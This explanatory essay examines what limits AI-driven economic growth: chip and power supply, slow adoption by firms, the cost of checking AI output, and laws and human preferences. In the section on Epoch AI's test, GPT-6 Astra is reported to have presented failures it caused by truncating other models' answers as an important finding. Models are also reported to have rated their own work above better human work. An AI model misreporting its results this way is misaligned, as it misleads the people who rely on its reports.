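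TSMC is expanding capacity on a large scale even without big price rises. It spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It has announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brings its planned total there to $265 billion. By October it had nearly 25 construction projects under way (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*), and analysts expected it to spend about $75 billion in 2027. It is also getting more out of its existing plants, for example by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

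Users economise on chips and electricity mainly through better software. If the estimated yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency applies to running models as well as training them, then 2.5 times as many new chips can do 7.5 times as much work of the same quality. A count of chips or gigawatts does not include this gain in efficiency.

### What can keep a shortage going

Long construction times do not by themselves limit growth. A supplier could double its capacity every year with plants that take three years to build, as long as it started early enough. But it would have to start building before the demand appeared.

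In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by 55% to 60% a year until 2029. If it had to start plants three years ahead, it would need to begin expanding immediately to about four times its present AI capacity. If demand then grew only half as fast as forecast, nearly half of that capacity would stand idle.

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. In July he said he discounted customers' figures, because they were all aggressive and "all the truth together is not a truth". Discounting them is sensible, since several customers may be planning to win the same market, but such caution helps explain the present shortage. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT launched, TSMC was cutting its investment plans because sales of other chips had slumped. It spent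 only about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024.

TSMC's caution does much more harm because its customers lack other suppliers. A customer that leaves TSMC has to learn another manufacturer's technology, redesign its chip, test it and wait for production to build up. Wei estimates that this takes about five years. By that estimate, buyers who wanted more chips in 2026 would have had to choose a second supplier around 2021.

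Money could also run out. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly, but could become impossible to finance if investors lose confidence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth in computing might depart from its trend.

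Local opposition is the hardest obstacle to remove with money. US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures proposed various restrictions on construction, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

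So far this mostly constrains where companies build. A developer rejected by one town can try another, although it may lose years if it has to reapply for a grid connection. Data centres are also easier to build elsewhere than houses, because AI models can serve customers from far away. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Shulman accepted that rich countries restrict building at great cost, but pointed out that China and Dubai still build whole cities very quickly. Votes would matter much more if whole states, or several of the countries with the most capital, adopted similar restrictions.

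### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about physical inputs have a mixed record. Epoch AI published the most detailed one in 2024, estimating how large a training run could be by 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as the reference point, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
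|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 used, would likely be possible by 2030. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computing as Llama 3.1, but more efficient chips, simpler arithmetic and longer training would together cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

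The forecast expected electricity to become the limit first and chips second. In 2026 chips became the limit first, at least according to TSMC's customers. The forecast could still be right, because it concerns a single training run in 2030, not general supply in 2026. A 6-gigawatt site would be several times larger than Hyperion, so power may yet limit the largest runs. But anyone who used the forecast to plan for 2026 would have prepared for a shortage of electricity rather than chips.

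Epoch AI correctly named packaging and memory as the tightest constraints on chip production. It thought wafers were unlikely to be the main problem, because Nvidia's H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024. Two years later, TSMC was short of its most advanced wafers too.

The supply of chips looks likely to exceed the forecast. Epoch AI calculated that the 2030 run would require worldwide production of about 100 million chips as powerful as an H100. Google's TPUs alone added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, as much as the high-end projection for all H100 sales in 2024. If TPU shipments keep growing at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year, their total will pass the equivalent of 100 million H100s by mid-2029. That growth rate is a big assumption, but other companies' chips would add to the total.

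TSMC's forecast for its AI chip revenue was far too low. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei said that AI processors made up about 6% of revenue and would grow by nearly 50% a year for five years, reaching a share in the low teens. By 2025, AI accelerators' share of revenue had already reached the high teens. That was roughly $22 billion, about two and a half times what 50% annual growth would have produced. The forecast was also inconsistent, because if total revenue grew by 15% to 20% a year, as TSMC then expected, 50% growth in AI chips would have raised their share to about 20%, not the low teens.

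On the same call, TSMC said it lacked enough skilled workers to install equipment at its first Arizona plant, and expected this to delay production until 2025. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and the bottleneck ended in less than two years, with mass production beginning in the last quarter of 2024.

The prediction about data cannot be tested until about 2029. In 2025 Epoch AI still expected training data to keep growing until 2030. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic in 2026, which gives no sign so far that a lack of data is limiting progress.

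### Limits on a much larger economy

A growing economy can make more chips, memory and power stations, so shortages of them cannot permanently cap output near its present level. In 2026, these shortages mostly caused delays.

Chip manufacturing could also slow growth in computing for longer. AI has been taking over capacity that used to serve other products. The part of TSMC's business that includes AI chips grew from 44% of revenue in mid-2023 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 33% to 21%. Once AI uses most of the capacity, further growth will depend on new plants and better chips. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC's wafer capacity would grow by about 27% a year if its investment grew by 50% a year. If each wafer also yielded about 40% more computing every year, in line with the trend in computing per dollar, total computing would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead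 of 2.5-fold.

That would be a serious slowdown for AI companies, but an input that grows by 80% a year is a weak explanation for the whole economy growing by only 3%. Someone who expects AI to add little to growth therefore needs a further reason, such as work that computers can't do or a collapse in investment.

Raw materials raise the same issue on a larger scale. If an essential material were becoming a tight bottleneck, its share of total spending should rise steeply, as memory's share of data centre budgets has. Yet for at least two centuries, people have spent only a minority of their income on raw materials, even as output grew enormously. They found new deposits, used less or switched to other materials. With more machines and AI labour, they could do more of all three. This history makes it unlikely that materials would stop the economy from growing another tenfold. It is much weaker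 evidence about a thousandfold increase, which would go far beyond anything since the Industrial Revolution.

Energy use on Earth has a ceiling, which can be roughly estimated. Shulman puts humanity's energy use at about 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% to 10% of that sunlight would supply 1,000 to 2,000 times as much energy as people use now. Beyond some point, the planet could not get rid of the waste heat, whatever the source of the energy. If energy use grew in step with output, reaching this range would take more than 230 years at 3% annual growth and 26 to 29 years at 30%, or longer if machines became more efficient. Explosive growth on Earth would therefore have to end within a few decades, but by then the economy could be a thousand times its present size.

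## How long firms take to put AI to use

Chips in a data centre add nothing to the output of an insurer or a hospital until people there use them. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from first availability to productive everyday use. Many people who expect slow growth from AI think diffusion will take decades, however good the models become. Others think people mostly cite slow diffusion as an excuse for models that can't yet do the work.

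### From a capable model to a more productive firm

An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to give the model access to policies, past claims and customer records, which may sit in several old databases with different formats. Staff have to learn which claims the model handles well, someone has to check its decisions, and the company has to know who pays if it wrongly rejects a claim. Even then, a clerk who finishes a file in half the time saves little if the file waits a week for a surveyor's report. To get the full benefit, managers have to rearrange the work, perhaps so that simple claims never reach a clerk, and decide what the clerks should do instead.

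Economists call this spending on training, reorganisation, data and equipment complementary investment, and it can cost far more than the technology. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that investors valued each dollar of computers inside a large US company at about ten dollars. They attributed most of the difference to the new skills and ways of working that came with the computers. Some of the difference may instead arise because well-run companies buy more computers. Because firms pay these costs before they benefit, measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

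The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: developers build a capable model, they turn it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organisations, and sometimes laws, change to fit it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove the barriers in the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

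They also point out that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, the company's most capable, nearly a year after their release. This is good evidence that people can ignore a capability they already have access to. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a single product change removed a barrier that had lasted for months. AI companies have also started to work on the later stages. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models to their work.

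Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI progress to stall. They write that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change whether anyone accepts their view. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether it is right, but measures of how firms use AI might.

### The electric motor

The usual precedent for slow diffusion is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened.

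A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working, and a repair to the shaft stopped every machine.

Many early buyers of electric motors kept their shafts and belts and replaced only the engine that drove them. This saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor and got rid of the shafts. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, and repair one while the others kept running.

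Few owners wanted to abandon a factory that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly as companies built new plants. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn to design for it. Yearly manufacturing productivity growth rose by five percentage points in the 1920s, and David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account for about half of that increase. Industries that electrified quickly were often expanding anyway, so some of that effect may have come from new plants in general.

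Factory electrification shows that a good technology can take decades to pay off, but it is less useful for predicting how long AI will take. Power was a small part of a factory's costs, so replacing a steam engine with an electric motor could not save much, and most of the benefit had to come from redesigning the factory. Labour, by contrast, receives about two thirds of GDP, so if AI could take over existing jobs with nothing else changed, the savings would be large from the start. An insurer can also test a new claims process alongside the old one without constructing a new building.

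### Checking what AI produces

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, of Oxford University, thinks AI has a problem that earlier computers mostly didn't have. AI can produce a legal brief or code that looks right but is wrong. A spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake through a whole budget, but it doesn't make up its own arithmetic. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Frey calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax". Where somebody is accountable for the result, AI output is only a draft, and people shift from producing the work to supervising it.

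In one example, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion full of invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, AI drafts it almost instantly, and the person does the task by hand whenever the draft turns out to be unusable. Then

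average time = checking time + share of drafts that fail × 10 hours

| Checking time | Drafts that fail | Average time | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30% | 5 hours | twice as fast |
| 2 hours | 5% | 2.5 hours | 4 times as fast |
| 2 hours | none | 2 hours | 5 times as fast |
| 6 hours | 50% | 11 hours | slower |

The evidence Frey cites covers a similar range. In a large study of customer support, where answers to standard questions are easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more than that, and the most experienced staff gained little. In a randomised trial, by contrast, experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence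 about the models of late 2026, but it does show that an AI draft can take more time than it saves.

Better models raise the share of usable drafts, but the speed-up in the table cannot exceed five times because checking still takes two hours. Frey cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, whose version of the weak-link argument is that people's limited capacity to check results and take responsibility for them becomes the constraint once AI makes the work itself nearly free.

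Firms don't check everything. Spending two hours checking a draft makes sense only if the expected loss from an error is greater than two hours of work. If an error does damage equivalent to 100 hours of work, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 2% of drafts contain one. If the damage is equivalent to 10,000 hours, the error rate has to fall below 0.02%. More reliable AI could therefore remove the need for checking in much of marketing or routine programming long before it does in surgery or bridge design. Frey says that agents make errors more serious, since a program that moves money or deletes a database does more damage than one that writes a bad paragraph.

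In the longer term, Frey worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so train fewer of the experts they need to check AI's work. This shortage would do less harm if AI could reliably check its own work within ten or twenty years.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, largely because the surveys ask different people different questions.

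The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey of AI use by firms, sending questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% had by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then began asking about AI in "any" business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would make this change of wording look like a boom in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes another change that may affect the results. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

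On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a set of charts of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's averages for October are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 28% for size groups below 100. Weighting each firm by its number of employees therefore gives a higher figure, 32% around the end of 2025, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

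Other estimates of AI adoption are much higher. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that 46.6% of businesses in its spending data use AI. Ramp sells company payment cards, and its customers are probably keener on new software than the average business. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI.

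Surveys of workers differ too. The Real-Time Population Survey found that the share of US workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year as a user. For *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), McKinsey asked companies about operating profit, which is closer to what matters for growth.

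| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | about 10% in late 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | US firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% in October 2026 |
| Ramp | businesses in its spending data that use AI | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
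| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% in November 2025 |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| McKinsey | companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before |

Most of this use is light. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If a whole workforce did the same, and each hour with AI produced as much as two hours without it, a 40-hour week would produce about 4% more. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three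 years.

Firms' plans have so far predicted their use of AI fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned early in 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The October figure was slightly higher.

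### Faster than computers, but how much faster?

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that about 40% of US adults under 65 used it within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers about 20% after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as personal computers did.

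Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that PCs were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. By their reading of the same study, generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The objection is fair, and it also applies to comparisons with electricity. If AI use among US firms keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, half of them will use it by about 2030, only seven years after the Census Bureau began asking. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. But those figures measure power actually used, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if one employee asks a chatbot for help once a fortnight. Measured by hours of work, AI use in 2025 was roughly at the level electric motors had reached in 1899.

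Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI, and it has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to the Fortune report on its securities filing. The share of US firms using AI grew by less than half over that period. Some of the difference comes from consumers, foreign customers and business won from rivals, but much of the growth must have come from customers who already used AI and began to spend far more on it. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

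In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Professional-level forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The $100 billion is a very large sum for such young companies but equals only about 0.3% of US GDP. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, describe the same contrast. They find that AI developers now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

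### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Dwarkesh Patel, who pressed Cowen on bottlenecks in their interview, rejects slow diffusion as an explanation for AI's limited economic effect so far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities". Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and a digital worker as capable as a person would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Employers take a risk with every new hire because they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but they could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could fit into the economy straight away, as skilled immigrants do.

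Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why people are valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next task will be different again, and nobody will build a separate training programme for each, whereas a person can learn them from a few comments. Patel expects AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

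Patel's main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, smaller than those earnings. That exaggerated the gap even then. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, a ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion, and Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was nearly twice as much. By July 2026 the gap for OpenAI and Anthropic together was about 300-fold. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and it may well get there sooner.

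The larger problem with this evidence is that revenue would be low if the models couldn't do the work, but also if they could and firms had not yet reorganised to use them. A test of the models' ability has to exclude the effect of firms' slow adoption.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers tested six models on 11 tasks from the jobs of its own staff, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no help. The researchers marked the results against the standard they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that they could safely hand the task over.

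The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier parts of each task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

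A second round followed in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which makes it less likely that AI will soon take over the checking.

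These results support Patel on the main point. The models had the access and background information that real firms are slow to provide, and they still couldn't do the jobs. But the results come from one small organisation with demanding standards, and a model that fails to replace a researcher can still save that researcher a lot of time. The models also got only one attempt and no feedback, which is a harsher test than most new employees face.

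Epoch AI's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adoption was quick once the model was good enough. If this happens elsewhere, use could rise abruptly. A model that improves from 65% to 95% of the required standard may save a firm only some editing, while the last few points let the firm hand over the task. Patel expects something similar because the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so AI that matched them could have an explosive effect.

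### Capable staff in slow organisations

Patel's comparison with immigrants works best for a single hire. A firm hiring one more accountant already has a desk, a manager, a payroll and a procedure for handling mistakes. It can give an AI accountant much the same role, and the savings could be large. But if the firm could have ten thousand accountants for the price of one, it would have to rethink what accounting is for, just as factory owners had to rethink their buildings when they could put a motor on every machine.

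Many organisations employ very capable people and still change slowly. Air traffic control has plenty of engineers who understand modern computers, but replacing a system that has to keep running all day requires agreement among many parties. Another thousand brilliant engineers would not obviously produce that agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such coordination problems as the least predictable part of diffusion.

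When Wiblin and Harris interviewed Carl Shulman, Wiblin suggested that companies might let AI do everything except make the important decisions, so that a slow human chief executive would hold everything else back. Shulman replied that management is one of the most attractive uses of AI, because managers earn high wages and their decisions matter so much. Once AI could do the job, shareholders would have a strong incentive to let it, especially if the alternative was bankruptcy. Where rules still required a human decision, a person could sign what the AI recommended, as chief executives and politicians already sign work by their staff.

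AI could plausibly speed up its own adoption, because most complementary investment consists of the kind of work it may learn to do. Connecting old databases, rewriting procedures, training staff and planning a reorganisation all take skilled labour, which AI could make cheap, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. But current models are not yet capable enough. In Epoch AI's test, they did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended tasks that required judgement, as redesigning a company does. Firms could also save time by approving an AI's recommendations unchecked, but only if those recommendations were reliable enough.

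Competition would not push all organisations equally hard. A retailer that is slow to adopt AI can lose customers to a faster one, but a tax office has no competitors, and a hospital or university may survive for decades on reputation and public money. Even in competitive industries, new firms need time to grow. A firm that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes nine years to reach half, or four and a half years if it doubles every six months. Existing firms would probably start copying it well before then. Yotzov and colleagues already find more AI use among younger and more productive firms.

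A constant delay in adopting AI would only postpone growth, as would the time it takes to build a chip plant. If firms always took ten years to make full use of a new model, the economy of 2040 would run on AI from 2030. Slow adoption would keep growth low permanently only if the delay kept getting longer, or if some organisations that produce essential things always stayed slow.

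## Laws, human preferences and demand

Better technology does not by itself remove limits set by laws, human preferences or weak demand. Even if every firm learned to use AI well overnight, a city could refuse permission for a block of flats that robots could build cheaply, parents could insist on a human nanny, and a factory could run short of customers. How much these limits would slow growth depends on how long they last and how much of people's spending they affect.

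### Drug approval

In Cowen's example, AI comes up with ten times as many good ideas for drugs while the regulator approves them at the same rate. Patients would still gain something, because the approved drugs would be better. Suppose companies have 500 candidates a year and the regulator can approve 50. With 5,000 candidates, companies could submit the best 1% instead of the best 10%. If the value of candidates follows a bell curve, the value of the average approved drug would rise from about 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above that of the average candidate.

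But companies would need to know which drug candidates are best before testing them on people, and mostly they don't. Testing is also expensive. The economist Eli Dourado, who argued in 2023 that AI would do little for growth without political reform, cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he blames mostly on dysfunction in the industry. That increase raises the cost of a trial with 2,000 patients from $20 million to $1 billion. Ten times as many candidates would require ten times as many trials, so companies might run out of money and volunteers even if the regulator still had time to review more trials. AI could ease this shortage without any change in the law. If it doubled the share of candidates that pass their trials, the same spending would produce twice as many drugs.

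Governments have relaxed drug rules when people were visibly dying because of delays. After years of protest by AIDS activists, the US regulator began in 1992 to approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test. In December 2020 it authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A promising treatment for dementia could create similar pressure. But even the vaccine trials took months and required tens of thousands of volunteers.

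### Housing, energy and transport

Dourado thinks politics is also the main obstacle in housing, energy and transport. He doesn't doubt the technology. In the days of dial-up modems, he saw online video demonstrated at about one frame a second and decided it would never work. He was wrong, but says he would have been right to predict that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth. Media accounts for perhaps 2% of world GDP, so even an endless supply of excellent entertainment would add little.

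Shulman's strongest case is housing. He told Wiblin that in very restrictive cities such as New York and San Francisco, homes cost several times as much as they cost to build. Suppose a flat costs $300,000 to build and sells for $900,000. If robots halve the building cost but the city permits no extra flats, buyers still compete for the same number of homes, so the price stays at $900,000 and the landowner gains the $150,000 saved on construction.

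AI could entrench this rule. If it made people richer, they would bid up the price of scarce homes, and existing homeowners, who vote in local elections, would have more to lose from new building. But reform is possible. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, and the number of new homes it approved each year roughly doubled within five years.

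Energy rules can change much faster. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany passed a law in May 2022 to speed up permits for gas terminals, and the first one opened that December. By contrast, the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and no president ordered the regulator to lift the ban until 2025. Germany faced a winter without enough gas, while few Americans noticed what they were losing because of the supersonic ban. Rules seem to change quickly when the people who can change them would suffer from the delay, which suggests that housing rules will change slowly.

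To estimate roughly how much these sectors could limit growth, suppose housing, energy, transport and health take 40% of spending and never improve, while AI makes everything else unlimited. By the weak-link formula, output would still rise by 48% at σ = 0.3 and by 150% at σ = 0.5. Spread over 15 years, that would add about 2.7 or 6.3 percentage points to annual growth. So if Dourado is right about all four sectors, growth of 30% a year could not last more than about three and a half years, even at σ = 0.5, but AI could still raise growth a great deal. The assumption of no improvement is also pessimistic, since AI can already help doctors and plan delivery routes under existing law.

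Competition between countries might change rules that domestic politics would leave in place. The introduction to Wiblin and Harris' interview warns that a country which holds back could face rivals with economies 10 or 100 times as large as its own. If one country grew at 30% a year and another at 2%, the ratio of the first economy's size to the second's would rise about elevenfold in a decade. Few governments would ignore that, but the pressure begins only once some country is growing very fast. It also falls on national leaders, who would then have to overrule local planning boards.

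### Waymo's driverless cars

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). There had been similar incidents before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

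The regulator imposed the ban in response to a real fault. When a person drives into a construction site, the authorities can deal with that one driver, but Waymo's whole fleet runs on shared software, so another car might make the same mistake the next day. One argument against the ban is that the technology is already safer than people. Waymo says nobody was hurt in these incidents, and its own analyses report far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Most of the driving in those analyses was on city streets, however, so they are weaker evidence about freeways.

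The restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Better technology could therefore end the restriction, so this is a weaker example of a legal bottleneck than a city's limit on new homes. City rides also continued, at more than half a million a week. If driverless cars carried half of all commuters, there would be more reason to avoid a ban, because it would strand millions of people, but also more reason to impose one, because a software fault would endanger far more people.

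### Goods that people value because a person makes them

Some customers want a human waiter, a live musician or a handmade bowl, even when a machine could do the job just as well. Moll and Imas call such products "relational goods". They argue that double-digit growth would require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. They doubt such growth will happen soon, partly because people may spend their money on relational goods instead. Coyle expects economic value to shift towards human relationships, and perhaps towards handmade things, once machines can produce almost everything else for next to nothing.

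Shulman thinks people overestimate this preference because they picture today's machines, for example when they claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny. He argues that a robot built with mature technology could look after a child day and night, teach like the best tutor in the world, draw on experience with millions of other children and provide medical care in an emergency. It would never lose its temper or get lazy when the parents left the room. A human nanny has to sleep, so round-the-clock care requires a team of people, each of whom knows the child less well.

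He also argues that if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's care costs about what a parent earns in an hour, and most parents would not work all day and night to buy worse care for their child. Wiblin adds that in a very rich society few people would want to do the job.

This argument is convincing for childcare, where parents mainly want a safe and happy child, but less so where people value the human effort itself. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still watch humans play. The cost argument also doesn't show that spending on human work would be small, because people might buy only a few hours of it at an enormous price. Incomes might also be very unequal. If a few people owned the machines and everyone else had only their labour to sell, the owners could afford many human servants.

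### From 1% to 99% of spending

Shulman's extreme case is a society where people care only about time in front of the original *Mona Lisa*. AI can't make another original, so it would add nothing to what they value. But he finds it absurd that people would turn down a planet-sized palace and a private Hollywood for one more hour with the painting.

He then supposes that something only humans can provide grows from 1% to 99% of the economy, while everything else increases a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. In that case, he says, total consumption must have risen a hundredfold or more.

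The weak-link formula can test this. If the amount of human-only work stays fixed, its share of spending rises only because total output rises, and

new output / old output = (new share / old share)^(σ/(1−σ))

| Human-only work's share of spending at the start | Rise in output by the time it reaches 99%, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 times | 99 times | 970,000 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 9.9 times | 970 times |
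| 30% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 36 times |

Shulman's figures fit σ = 0.5 almost exactly. At that value, human-only work takes 99% of spending only after everything else has grown about 9,800-fold, and total output rises 99-fold. At σ = 0.3, the value in Jones and Tonetti's March paper, everything else needs to grow only 51-fold, and output rises sevenfold. Shulman therefore overstates the increase if tasks are as hard to substitute as Jones and Tonetti think. But a sevenfold increase is still very large, and would require growth of 14% a year over 15 years.

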